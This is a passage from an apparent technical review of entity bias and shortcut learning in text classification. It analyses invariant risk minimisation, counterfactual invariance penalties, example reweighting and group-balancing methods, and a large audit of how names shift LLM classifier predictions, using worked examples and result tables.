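Splitting the data arbitrarily can also do harm. If one environment contained all the real stories and the other all the fake ones, the best classifier for each would ignore the text and always give the same answer. A milder version of this problem arises if fakes make up half of the stories in one environment and three quarters in the other, even if real and fake stories keep their usual wording. The correct logit for any wording is then 1.1 higher in the second environment, so IRM would penalise the wording as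 well as the name.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, where colour replaced the name in the example and the percentages stayed the same. Standard training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on a test set where the link between colour and label was reversed. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9% respectively. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) note in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy on the reversed test set, but did not do the same for standard training.

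### Different penalties for causal and anti-causal tasks

IRM compares environments, but the method of Veitch and colleagues needs only one. It starts from counterfactual invariance, the requirement that changing some factor Z leave the prediction the same. Developers can't check this directly without versions of the same text that differ in Z. But a classifier that satisfies it can use only the part of the text that Z does not influence, and a causal graph shows what that part must be independent of. Developers can test for this independence on ordinary data if they have recorded Z for each text.

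In an anti-causal task, where the label influences the text, the condition is that the prediction is independent of Z among examples with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Suppose 90% of stories about the senator are real, but only 10% of stories about the mayor are, and a detector uses only the wording, which is right 75% of the time. It labels 75% of real stories "real", whichever politician they name. But across real and fake stories together, it labels 70% of the senator's "real" and only 30% of the mayor's. Penalising that overall difference would therefore penalise a detector that already ignores names.

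In a causal task where a confounder links Z to the label, the condition is that the prediction be independent of Z overall, f(X) ⊥ Z. For example, Z might be whether a product review is favourable, and the label whether readers find it helpful. Suppose buyers of some products both write more favourable reviews and vote more generously. Half of all reviews are detailed, whether favourable or not, and readers find them helpful at these invented rates:

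| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 90% | 50% |
| Brief | 50% | 10% |

A classifier that labels every detailed review "helpful" gives that label to half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, so it meets the overall condition. But among the reviews that readers found helpful, it correctly labels 64% of the favourable ones and 83% of the unfavourable ones. The penalty for anti-causal tasks would therefore push the classifier away from this sensible rule.

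If selection causes the link in a causal task, the condition within each label applies again, provided the link is purely spurious. A link is purely spurious if the part of the text that Z doesn't influence would be enough to predict the label had selection not created the link.

Veitch and colleagues enforce either condition by adding a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. One version compares the classifier's outputs for the two values of Z across all examples. The other compares them separately within each label and adds the results.

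They tested both penalties with BERT on Amazon clothing reviews. In one anti-causal task, they planted a cue by altering common words, such as changing "the" to "thexxxxx". Reversing the cue changed 1.4% of the predicted labels under the best within-label penalty and 2.8% under the best overall penalty. In a second anti-causal task, where the classifier predicted whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, they swapped positive and negative adjectives. The overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty. In both the helpfulness task and the tag task, the penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and label changed.

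Meeting the condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. A name could make some real stories look more credible and others less, leaving the overall distribution of outputs unchanged. Names are also harder to handle than sentiment because there are so many of them. Only one of the 29 Weibo training items about Trump was fake, which is too few to estimate the distribution of a detector's outputs for fake items about him. A developer would also first have to decide whether fake-news detection is causal or anti-causal, which depends on what the labels record.

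### Mixed results on text

Early tests of IRM on text were disappointing. Grunenwald and colleagues report that the WILDS developers found no consistent advantage over standard training on naturally occurring shifts. Dranker, He and Belinkov reported in 2021 that IRM helped little in natural language inference when the environments were the genres of MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

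Grunenwald and colleagues then tested IRM in nine settings, using three tasks under each of the three mechanisms described earlier: the label produces the cue, a hidden common cause produces both, or selection links them. For the first two mechanisms, they inserted neutral words such as "sun" and "moon" before common words throughout each text. For selection, they kept more of the texts in which the star rating or the length pointed to the correct label.

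When the label or selection created the link, the cue agreed with the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. When a hidden common cause created the link, the inserted word misrepresented that cause in 1% of examples in one environment and 10% in the other. The test data reversed the link completely. The classifier was a linear layer trained with λ = 100 on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small version of BERT from 2019.

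| Source of the link | Task | Link intact: standard / IRM | Link reversed: standard / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Review helpfulness | 81.4% / 75.8% | 11.7% / 67.2% |
| Label | News topic | 81.0% / 76.9% | 41.7% / 79.8% |
| Label | Film genre | 81.2% / 79.0% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Common cause | Review helpfulness | 86.9% / 83.3% | 50.1% / 63.8% |
| Common cause | News topic | 86.2% / 74.5% | 24.4% / 69.9% |
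| Common cause | Film genre | 74.0% / 71.8% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | Review helpfulness | 84.3% / 78.8% | 54.4% / 72.1% |
| Selection | News topic | 92.6% / 88.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% |
| Selection | Film genre | 79.4% / 71.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the feature's link to the label reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when it stayed intact. Its accuracy on reversed data was generally higher when the two training environments differed more, though even small differences helped.

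The results for a common cause are less certain than the rest. In the search for a good value of λ, standard training beat every version of IRM on reversed data in all twelve common-cause settings. On news topics with 20% of labels wrong, standard training scored 81.4%, compared with 77.0% for IRM at λ = 100. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless describe IRM as consistently better in this search, and they don't explain the conflict with the table above. They also chose λ by accuracy on reversed data, which a developer would not have before the shift.

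IRM's gains also depend on label noise. In the experiments where the label produced the cue, the researchers deliberately made 20% of the training labels wrong so that the text would not predict the label too well. In the search for λ, standard training scored 80.7% on reversed news-topic data when the labels were clean, and IRM at λ = 100 scored 73.3%. With 20% noise, standard training scored 41.0% and IRM scored 80.2%. IRM is therefore most useful when the genuine evidence is weak, as it may well be in fake-news detection.

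### Gender in biographies

The cue is less artificial in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. The classifier had to distinguish two professions, one mostly male and one mostly female. Names and pronouns often reveal gender. Grunenwald and colleagues selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of cases in one environment, 80% in the other and 0% in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels and raised λ to 1,000.

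Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% with standard training to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (from 58.4% to 85.3%). When the biographies are similar, words unrelated to gender distinguish the professions less well, so gender becomes relatively more useful. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

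In a harder task with six professions, a model with standard training scored 70.6% after the reversal, compared with 17% for guessing. That was a single run, but it suggests that the binary tasks made models unusually likely to use gender as a shortcut.

### When ignoring an actor's name pays off

The ActorCorr experiment is closer to entity bias, because the planted cues are real names. Morgan Freeman's name signalled a positive film review and Adam Sandler's a negative one, and one of the two appeared in 5% of training reviews. The name matched the label in every such review in one environment and in 85% of them in the other. Grunenwald and colleagues tested each review in three versions.

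| Version of the review | Standard training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| No planted name | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Planted name conflicts with the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM gains 9.7 points when the name misleads and loses 14.4 when it helps. If q is the share of planted names that agree with the label, the two methods are equally accurate when

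0.870q + 0.574(1 − q) = 0.726q + 0.671(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.097/0.241, or about 40%. On reviews with a planted name, IRM is therefore more accurate only if the name agrees with the label in fewer than about 40% of them. In the training data the figure was about 93%, so the link could weaken a great deal before IRM became the better choice.

IRM also loses 4.3 points on reviews without a planted name. Even if every planted name were misleading, IRM would be more accurate overall only if the names appeared in more than about 31% of reviews. A developer might still accept the loss if errors about particular people matter more than overall accuracy.

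A smaller λ lowers accuracy less. The next table shows accuracy over all three versions and how many points it falls when a conflicting name is planted. ACAC is the average of the falls for positive and negative reviews.

| Training | Accuracy | ACAC | Fall on negative reviews | Fall on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9% | 18.6 | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 | 17.9 | 11.4 |
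| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 8.2 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 6.1 | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At λ = 100, planting Sandler's name in a positive review raises accuracy by 5 points, so the classifier still responds to the name, but in the opposite direction. The rise counts as a negative value in ACAC, which makes the score look better than it should. When both changes are measured by absolute size, the classifier is least sensitive to the names at λ = 75.

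The penalty may also lower ACAC for reasons other than a name's instability. A name that appears in 5% of texts supplies only 5% of the average inside the penalty, and squaring shrinks its share further. IRM should therefore work better on common names than on rare ones. But at λ = 50 it lowered ACAC by 56% when the names appeared in 5% or 10% of reviews, and by only slightly more, 60%, when they appeared in 25%. A control run with names equally reliable in both environments would show how much of the reduction comes from the difference in reliability.

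Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that they planted most of the cues, built the environments themselves and kept the language model frozen. Their results don't contradict the earlier ones, since Dranker and colleagues also found IRM more useful with environments built to expose a known bias. No one has tested whether the gains would persist under full fine-tuning on data such as news divided by year.

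### What the theory predicts

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed link to the label and others have a link that varies by environment. If the text depends linearly on these features, IRM finds the right classifier only when there are more environments than varying features. With too few environments, some classifier that uses only the varying features has a lower training loss than the one that uses only the stable features.

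This fits IRM's success on planted cues, because two environments are enough for one varying feature. Real names are harder, because if each counted as a separate varying feature, the eight training years of the Weibo data would be enough for only seven names. Those years might be enough for more names if many of them varied together, for example because they belong to the same topic.

When the text depends on the features in a more complicated way, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a classifier can have a nearly perfect IRM score and still behave, on sufficiently different data, like one produced by standard training. If the varying links reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a classifier, but fine-tuning a whole language model leaves far more room for it than training a linear layer on a frozen encoder.

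Kamath and colleagues show that the practical penalty can fail even in a problem as small as the two-clue example. Suppose the wording indicates the correct label in 90% of stories in both years, while the name does so in 80% of stories in the first year and 75% in the second. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The table compares standard training, the original two-level version of IRM, and the practical version with a very large λ.

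| Method | Loss in first year | Loss in second year | Loss when the name is right in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Two-level IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version relies on the name more than standard training does. When both clues point to +1, it predicts 0.96, above the correct averages of 0.95 and 0.93 for the two years. When the wording points to +1 and the name to −1, it predicts 0.29, below the correct averages of 0.38 and 0.50. The penalty tests only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help, so these two errors cancel and the penalty is zero. Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021) likewise observe in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* that the penalty can be arbitrarily small even for a representation that is not invariant.

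In this example, all three methods still follow the wording when the clues conflict, so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same percentages, practical IRM did about as well as standard training. They also found that a very strong penalty can fail when the stable clue's accuracy varies even slightly. When that accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 75.5% across three environments, as it might through sampling alone, the only solution left was to predict zero every time.

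The same kind of cancellation can hide changes in several names' links to the label. Suppose the name-only rule has logits of ±1.73, and half the stories name the senator and half the mayor. The senator's name is right 90% of the time in the first year and 80% in the second, while the mayor's rises from 80% to 90%. The rule is right 85% of the time overall in both years, so the practical penalty is zero although both links have changed. The Weibo links also moved in opposite directions, with Messi's share of fakes rising and Nanjing's falling. Computing the penalty separately for each name would expose such changes, but it would require a list of names and enough examples of each one in every year.

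## Reweighting examples and balancing groups

IRM can penalise a classifier's reliance on a name even if nobody has listed that name. Developers who know what produced the link between a name and a label can remove the link more directly by changing how much each story counts in training.

### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

In the earlier football example, 80 of the 100 football stories are fake, compared with 30 of the 300 other stories, and half of the football stories name Lionel Messi. Suppose that a tenth of the other stories also name him, and that the dataset records each story's topic. Within each topic, his name is equally common in fake and real stories. Across the whole dataset, however, 54% of the stories that name him are fake, compared with 21% of those that don't.

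The topic U is a confounder of the name E and the label Y. Researchers call E ← U → Y a backdoor path because it leaves E through an arrow that points into it. The backdoor formula closes this path by averaging over topics:

P(Y | do(E = e)) = Σ_u P(Y | E = e, U = u) P(U = u)

For stories naming Messi, this gives 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 27.5%, the same as the overall share of fakes.

Inverse propensity weighting achieves the same result by changing the training data. The propensity P(e | u) is the probability that a story on topic u has the value e, here that it does or doesn't name Messi. Each story gets the weight

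w = P(e) / P(e | u)

so stories that are unusual for their topic count for more.

| Topic | Names Messi | Fake | Real | Weight | Fake, weighted | Real, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Yes | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 16 | 4 |
| Football | No | 40 | 10 | 1.60 | 64 | 16 |
| Other | Yes | 3 | 27 | 2.00 | 6 | 54 |
| Other | No | 27 | 243 | 0.89 | 24 | 216 |

After weighting, fakes make up 22 of the 80 stories that name Messi and 88 of the 320 that don't, which is 27.5% in both cases. Standard training on the weighted data can no longer lower its loss by using the name alone.

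Matching, a simpler alternative, pairs each story that names Messi with one on the same topic that doesn't. The matched data would contain about 43 fakes among the 80 stories that name him and about 43 among the 80 that don't, but matching would discard 240 of the original 400 stories. Researchers applied matching to fake news in 2020 and backdoor adjustment to sentiment analysis in 2021.

The weights break only the link they target, so football stories are still 80% fake in the weighted table, and a classifier can still learn to treat words like "goal" as signs of a fake story. The weights also make the data noisier. The 80 stories that name Messi are about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones, because the 30 from other topics carry three quarters of the weight. If no story outside football had named him, the propensity there would be zero and the weight would be undefined.

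### Balancing groups when the cause is unknown

Often nobody has recorded the confounder. Developers can then balance the groups defined by label and cue. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, derive weights for this:

w = 1 / (K · P(e | y))

where K is the number of values the cue can take. In the earlier data on the senator and the mayor, 90 of 100 real stories name the senator and 90 of 100 fake ones name the mayor. Each aligned story gets a weight of 0.56 and each conflicting one a weight of 5, so all four groups count as 50 stories.

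These weights remove the whole link between name and label, including any part that is good evidence for the label. Weighting by topic would keep any link that remained among stories on the same topic.

The main group methods differ in how many group labels they need. The most demanding is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. It needs to know the group of every training example and minimises the loss of the worst group:

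minimise over f the maximum over g of [ R_g(f) + C/√n_g ]

Here R_g is the average loss in group g, n_g is the group's size and C sets how much extra weight small groups receive. If a detector can use only the names in a story, standard training gives a loss of 0.11 on aligned stories and 2.30 on conflicting ones. With C at zero, Group DRO would train it to predict 50% for every story, giving a loss of 0.69 in every group. But a large network can memorise the few conflicting stories, and once its training loss is near zero in every group, minimising the maximum group loss no longer discourages the shortcut. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, which limits how closely the model can fit its training data.

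Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need group labels for the training data, though its developers used some in the validation data to choose settings. It first trains a classifier in the standard way and collects the examples that this classifier gets wrong. It then trains a second classifier to minimise

λ · Σ (loss on those errors) + Σ (loss on all other examples)

with λ greater than 1. If the first classifier relies on a name, many of its errors will be conflicting examples. Others will be stories that are difficult or have the wrong label, and JTT gives those more weight too. It also needs enough errors to work with. Ravuru and Srivastava left it out of their CivilComments experiments because BERT's error rate was only about 3%. In their inference experiments, JTT lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, a dataset the model had not trained on, from 80.1% to 75.4%.

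Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs group labels only for a small dataset. It takes a classifier trained in the standard way, freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer to minimise the average loss on equal numbers of examples from each group. This assumes that the frozen layers already represent the genuine evidence but the last layer gives it too little weight. The experiment by Chew and colleagues on Amazon reviews supports this, since retraining only the classification step recovered most of the lost accuracy. DFR fails when the evidence and the cue are too entangled for one layer to separate.

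### CCR

Zhou and Zhu's method, the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR), also retrains the last layer, but without group labels. It first fine-tunes BERT with an added layer of 128 or 150 features, penalising correlations between the features so that the evidence and the cue end up in different ones, and then freezes them.

For each text, CCR creates one counterfactual version of the feature vector for every feature, with that feature set to zero. It uses these to estimate each feature's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the chance that the label would be y with the feature and something else without it. The estimate is a lower bound:

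PNS_j ≥ max[0, P(y | all features) − P(y | feature j removed)]

If removing a feature lowers the probability of the correct label from 90% to 30%, the bound is 0.6. (Zhou and Zhu print the second term as the probability of the other labels, which would reward features whose removal changes nothing.) The last layer then minimises

average of w · [ cross-entropy − (λ/h) Σⱼ log PNS_j ]

where h is the number of features and PNS_j stands for the lower bound.

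The bound uses the classifier's probabilities, so it measures how much the prediction depends on a feature, not whether the feature causes the true label. In a real story about the senator, a feature representing his name can score highly. In a fake story about him, removing that feature would make the correct label more likely, so the bound is zero. Without the weights w, the aligned stories would therefore dominate.

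To estimate the weights, CCR treats the training examples that the first-stage model labelled correctly as the majority group within each label, and those it got wrong as the minority. If the model labelled 95 of 100 fake stories correctly, the formula would give each of the five errors a weight of 10 and each of the 95 correct ones a weight of 0.53. Zhou and Zhu point out that JTT and AFR, a version of DFR that gives more weight to examples the first model handled badly, are in effect other ways of estimating the same weights.

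The sum of logarithms may instead help because it favours spreading the prediction over many features. For example, two features with effects of 0.2 each score higher than two with effects of 0.5 and 0.02. That would discourage reliance on one strong cue even if the method never identified which features were causal.

The table shows average and worst-group accuracy for BERT. The figures for the other methods come from a 2023 paper by Qiu and colleagues, who introduced AFR.

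| Method | Uses group labels to train | CivilComments: average / worst group | MNLI: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 92.6% / 57.4% | 82.4% / 67.9% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% / 69.3% | 78.6% / 72.6% |
| AFR | No | 89.8% / 68.7% | 81.4% / 73.4% |
| CCR | No | 90.0% / 70.7% | 80.7% / 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% / 69.9% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| DFR | Yes | 87.2% / 70.1% | 82.1% / 74.7% |

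CCR has the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods without group labels. It also slightly exceeds the two methods that use them on CivilComments, but it is 2.5 points behind Group DRO on MNLI. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once, however. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran standard training on CivilComments three times, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so CCR's 0.6-point lead over DFR there could easily be chance.

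Zhou and Zhu also tested CCR on two of the planted shortcuts described earlier. When the shortcut was the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway in Yelp reviews, worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with standard training and 88.7% with CCR. Using only the penalty on correlations between features gave 86.6%. Adding the weights raised this to 87.0%, and the counterfactual term added the remaining 1.7 points. These scores are consistent with a worst group of 231 test reviews. If the group was that size, the counterfactual term corrected a net four reviews.

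For the shortcut in beer reviews, Zhou and Zhu measured how much comments about aroma and appearance influenced predictions in 200 reviews, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words of a text. The comments' influence was roughly a ninth as large under CCR as under standard training, while JTT nearly doubled it for low ratings. This is more direct evidence that CCR reduced reliance on the cue, although the influence was small under every method.

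### What balancing changes on CivilComments

The gains on CivilComments may come largely from a change in how readily the classifier answers "toxic". According to Zhou and Zhu's counts, 58% of the toxic training comments mention a demographic group, compared with 38% of the harmless ones. Mild weights, between 0.8 and 1.3, are enough to remove that link. But only 11% of the comments are toxic, so making all the groups the same size also makes toxic comments more than four times as common. That moves every logit by about 2 towards "toxic", the same shift that complicated the comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers.

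Ravuru and Srivastava's results give some support to this explanation. For each cue it has discovered and verified, their system, UNMASK, groups the training examples by label and by whether the cue is present. It samples the same number from each group and pools the samples for all the cues. DFR then retrains the last layer on this pool. The researchers repeated the procedure with cues from simpler searches.

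| Source of the groups, BERT with DFR | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words that also pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's proposals, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

The ten words in the second row are all insults, so those groups contain no information about identity. Using them still raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points on average, though the result varied a lot between runs. UNMASK beats the best simpler search by 3.7 points, and its slightly higher average accuracy suggests that it does more than make the classifier label more comments toxic. Moving the standard classifier's threshold until it flagged the same share of comments as UNMASK would show how much more.

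UNMASK reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% with BERT and 72.1% with RoBERTa, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues published for DFR with hand-labelled groups. Developers can therefore get similar results without paying people to mark which comments mention which identities. The hand-labelled figure comes from separate experiments, so the small difference in UNMASK's favour is weak evidence that it performs better. Dropping the one cue that had failed a stricter causal test on BERT improved the result by 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation between runs.

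The same groups can have the opposite effect with another method. When Ravuru and Srivastava used a product of experts instead of DFR, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's cues and 69.3% with the simple word list. For each of the eight identities, the classifier using UNMASK's cues flagged fewer harmless comments as toxic but missed more toxic ones.

### Results on word overlap

On HANS, which tests whether natural language inference models rely on word overlap, Ravuru and Srivastava's best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's original accuracy was barely better than guessing, and its improved accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three runs.

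That method combines a product of experts with inverse propensity weights. The product of experts alone gave BERT 63.8%, so the weights added only about a point. DFR did not improve BERT's robustness here, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples by 3.4 points. It left RoBERTa's results roughly unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that one retrained layer cannot separate grammatical patterns spread over three labels. A single layer can probably discount an insult or a religious term more easily than the order of the words in two sentences.

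Some methods also alter the frozen representation. LEACE, for example, erases the directions in the feature vector that reveal a cue. It raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 65.4%, but lowered accuracy by about 15 points on MNLI, where overlap and meaning are harder to separate. Bansal and Sharma warn of such losses, because cues are often entangled with the rest of the sentence. PRIFT, a 2026 method, uses prompts that describe the confounder to alter the representation.

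### Weights for news about unseen events

A new event brings names and topics that belong to no existing group. In *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025) tried to prepare a detector for this with FNDCD, which estimates each training story's weight from the story itself. The detector receives a post and the network of comments and reposts that followed it. One part predicts the label, and another predicts which posts are connected.

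FNDCD assumes that a share π of the training stories are free of bias from a particular event. The weight of a story is the estimated probability that it is one of them:

weight = π·a / (π·a + (1 − π)·b)

Here a is the probability that the model gives to the story's actual label and connections, and b is their probability under a fixed random distribution that represents biased stories. With π = 0.7 and b = 0.25, a story with a = 0.6 gets a weight of 0.85, and one with a = 0.05 gets 0.32. Training alternates between estimating the weights and improving the model, and the finished detector doesn't use the weights.

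FNDCD gives less weight to stories that the model fits poorly, whereas JTT and CCR give them more. Reducing their weight makes sense if they are noisy or eccentric. But if the model has learned to treat a senator's name as a sign that a story is real, the poorly fitted stories are the fake ones about that senator, and FNDCD would give less weight to the examples that could correct the shortcut.

Gong and colleagues trained FNDCD on general news from Twitter and tested it on 399 Weibo stories about Covid-19, then trained it on Weibo and tested it on 400 Covid-19 stories from Twitter. Its accuracy was 75.4% on the Weibo test and 69.3% on the Twitter test, while the best of eight other detectors reached 63.1% and 62.1%. About 63% of the stories in both test sets are fake, so none of the other detectors did better than labelling every story fake. The researchers tuned π but left the other detectors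 at their default settings. On the Twitter test, FNDCD also had a lower F1 for true stories than RoBERTa (0.51 against 0.59).

These tests change the language, platform and topic at once. A detector trained on English posts has had little chance to learn how Chinese posts write the same names, so reduced entity bias probably explains little of the gain.

### Rare names and empty groups

CivilComments has only 16 groups, but grouping by 5,000 names and two labels would make 10,000, most of them tiny. In the Weibo training data, only one of the 29 items naming Trump was fake. To raise the share of fakes among them to the overall 25%, that item would need a weight of 7.25 and each real one a weight of 0.78. A quarter of the total weight on items naming Trump would then fall on a single post, which a network can memorise. If DFR cut the groups to the size of the smallest, it would keep only one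 fake and one real item naming Trump. Group DRO could focus much of its training on that one fake post, because the term C/√n_g puts the most extra emphasis on the smallest groups.

One remedy is to merge names into broader categories, as CivilComments does with identities. But merging can hide the fact that some names are linked to fake items and others to real ones. Assuming no training item mentions more than one of them, Messi, Trump, Huawei and Jack Ma appear in 86 items, of which 17 (20%) are fake. This is close to the overall rate of 25%, so balancing the merged group would change little, even though the share of fakes ranges from 0% to 57% across the individual names.

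Smoothing keeps the names separate but moves each name's estimated share of fake items towards the overall rate of 25%. Adding 20 imaginary items, 25% of them fake, would raise the estimate for Trump from 3% to 12% and reduce the weight of the one fake item from 7.25 to about 2. Training would be more stable, but only about 8% of the weighted items naming him would be fake, so much of the link between his name and the label would remain.

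JTT, AFR and CCR avoid the counting problem by using the first model's errors instead of names. With two labels, CCR always has four groups, however many names the data contain. The one fake item about Trump can therefore share a group with conflicting items about other people. The classifier may then learn to rely less on names in general, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

These methods don't help when every training example that mentions a name has the same label. All eight training items about Messi were real, so reweighting them adds no evidence about fake stories that name him. Masking his name or putting it into fake stories about other footballers would at least break the link between his name and the "real" label in the training data.

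## Entity bias in large language models used as classifiers

Reweighting can break the link between a name and a label only if developers have labelled training examples, and a developer who prompts a large language model to classify texts may have none. The developer writes an instruction, such as "Decide whether this story is real or fake", adds the story and takes the model's most probable answer. If a senator's name makes the model more likely to answer "real", the link may come from pretraining, when another organisation trained the model to predict words in a huge collection of text that the developer can't rebalance.

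The prompt is another possible source of shortcuts. It often contains a few labelled examples, and in-context learning lets the model work out the task from these without any change to its parameters. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the shortcuts a model brings to the prompt "instinctive" and those it takes from the examples "acquired". In one experiment they review, GPT-4, a 2023 model, had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13 places) and below 3% for all others, although the rule is the same. What a model saw often in pretraining can therefore strongly affect its answers, and names are an obvious case to test.

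### An audit with 1.9 billion predictions

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) put different names into the same sentence and measured how the prediction changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, with "X" in place of the name and a label fixed in advance. In one, X publishes an ambitious policy plan, but its funding claims collapse when partners try to verify them. The correct label is "not credible", whichever country replaces X. Random keywords kept the sentences varied, and the instructions ruled out real places and identifiable events.

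The audit covers 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies, with four tasks for each kind of entity. For countries, the models judged the credibility of an action, the urgency of a humanitarian crisis, the seriousness of a breach of international law and the sentiment of the sentence. Combining every sentence with every suitable name gives 9.9 million inputs. The researchers ran each input through sixteen models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of the prompt, for a total of about 1.9 billion predictions.

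Each label l has a weight w_l, with higher weights for more favourable labels, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". The raw score of entity e in sentence t is the average weight under the model's probabilities:

s(e, t) = Σ_l w_l · P(l | t, e)

The next step compares this with the scores of all entities of the same kind in the same sentence, which have mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t:

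δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ_t) / σ_t

An entity's bias score is the average of δ over sentences and tasks. A score of zero means the model treats the name like the average name, though the name may still affect the output. The table gives some of the most extreme scores over all models, languages and prompts.

| | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern +0.55, Alexei Navalny +0.50 | Donald Trump −0.87, Silvio Berlusconi −0.63 |
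| Countries and territories | Sweden +0.62, Denmark +0.60 | North Korea −1.26, Gaza Strip −1.01 |
| Companies | Google +0.82, Microsoft +0.69 | PDVSA −0.59, Zimbabwe Defence Industries −0.54 |

Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, and those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Western countries averaged +0.277 and the Global South −0.053. Female politicians averaged +0.075 and male politicians −0.019. Women made up a fifth of the list but had all ten of the highest scores for leadership.

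The same name can have opposite effects in different tasks. Israel averaged +0.149 in three tasks but −0.427 when the models judged breaches of international law. Financial companies scored +0.103 for the quality of their products and −0.139 for regulatory violations. A developer therefore can't measure a model's bias towards a company on one task and apply the figure to others.

For little-known politicians, the models may respond more to the spelling of the name than to the person. The pairs of politicians that the models treated most alike, such as Piotr Zgorzelski and Piotr Grzymowicz, usually shared a first name.

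### How large the shifts are

The bias score measures how consistently a name moves the prediction, but it is a poor measure of how far. Suppose that, in some sentence, the probability of "credible" averages 10% across countries. A score of −1.26 then corresponds to a probability of 3.7% if the standard deviation between countries is 5 percentage points, but 9.4% if it is 0.5 points.

The change in F1 is a better measure of the practical damage. When the sentences named North Korea, F1 was 0.10 below the average for all countries, and 0.16 below it in the credibility task, where the average was 0.87. The loss was 0.03 for Navalny and 0.04 for the main department of Ethiopia's defence industry. Most names produced an F1 close to the average, and none produced a significantly higher one. Even names with positive scores tended to lower F1, because a bias towards "credible" can cause errors on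 sentences that support the opposite label.

Some of these shifts may not be mistakes. The audit counts every effect of a name as bias because it assumes the sentence alone determines the label. That assumption is plausible for credibility. But the regulatory violation task has six levels, from "no violation" to "fraud", and the average F1 on it was only 0.375. If the wording leaves open whether a violation is "major" or "severe", the company's record could be legitimate evidence, as the reporter's byline was for the editor. Elbouanani and colleagues concede that their scores may partly reflect knowledge about the world.

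The artificial sentences probably did not cause the pattern. Bias scores on them correlated with bias scores on sentences from four existing datasets, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.98, mostly above 0.8. However, GPT-5.1 had rewritten some of the sentences from those datasets to remove clues to the original entity.

### Model size, language and prompt

The next table shows the average size of the bias scores, ignoring their sign. The rows average over different settings, so only figures within a row are comparable.

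| Comparison | Average size of score |
|---|---|
| Larger models / smaller models | 0.105 / 0.076 |
| English / Russian / Chinese | 0.203 / 0.088 / 0.085 |
| Qwen3 / Qwen2.5, similar sizes | 0.217 / 0.182 |
| With examples in the prompt / without | 0.092 / 0.074 |
| Numbers as labels / words as labels | 0.088 / 0.076 |

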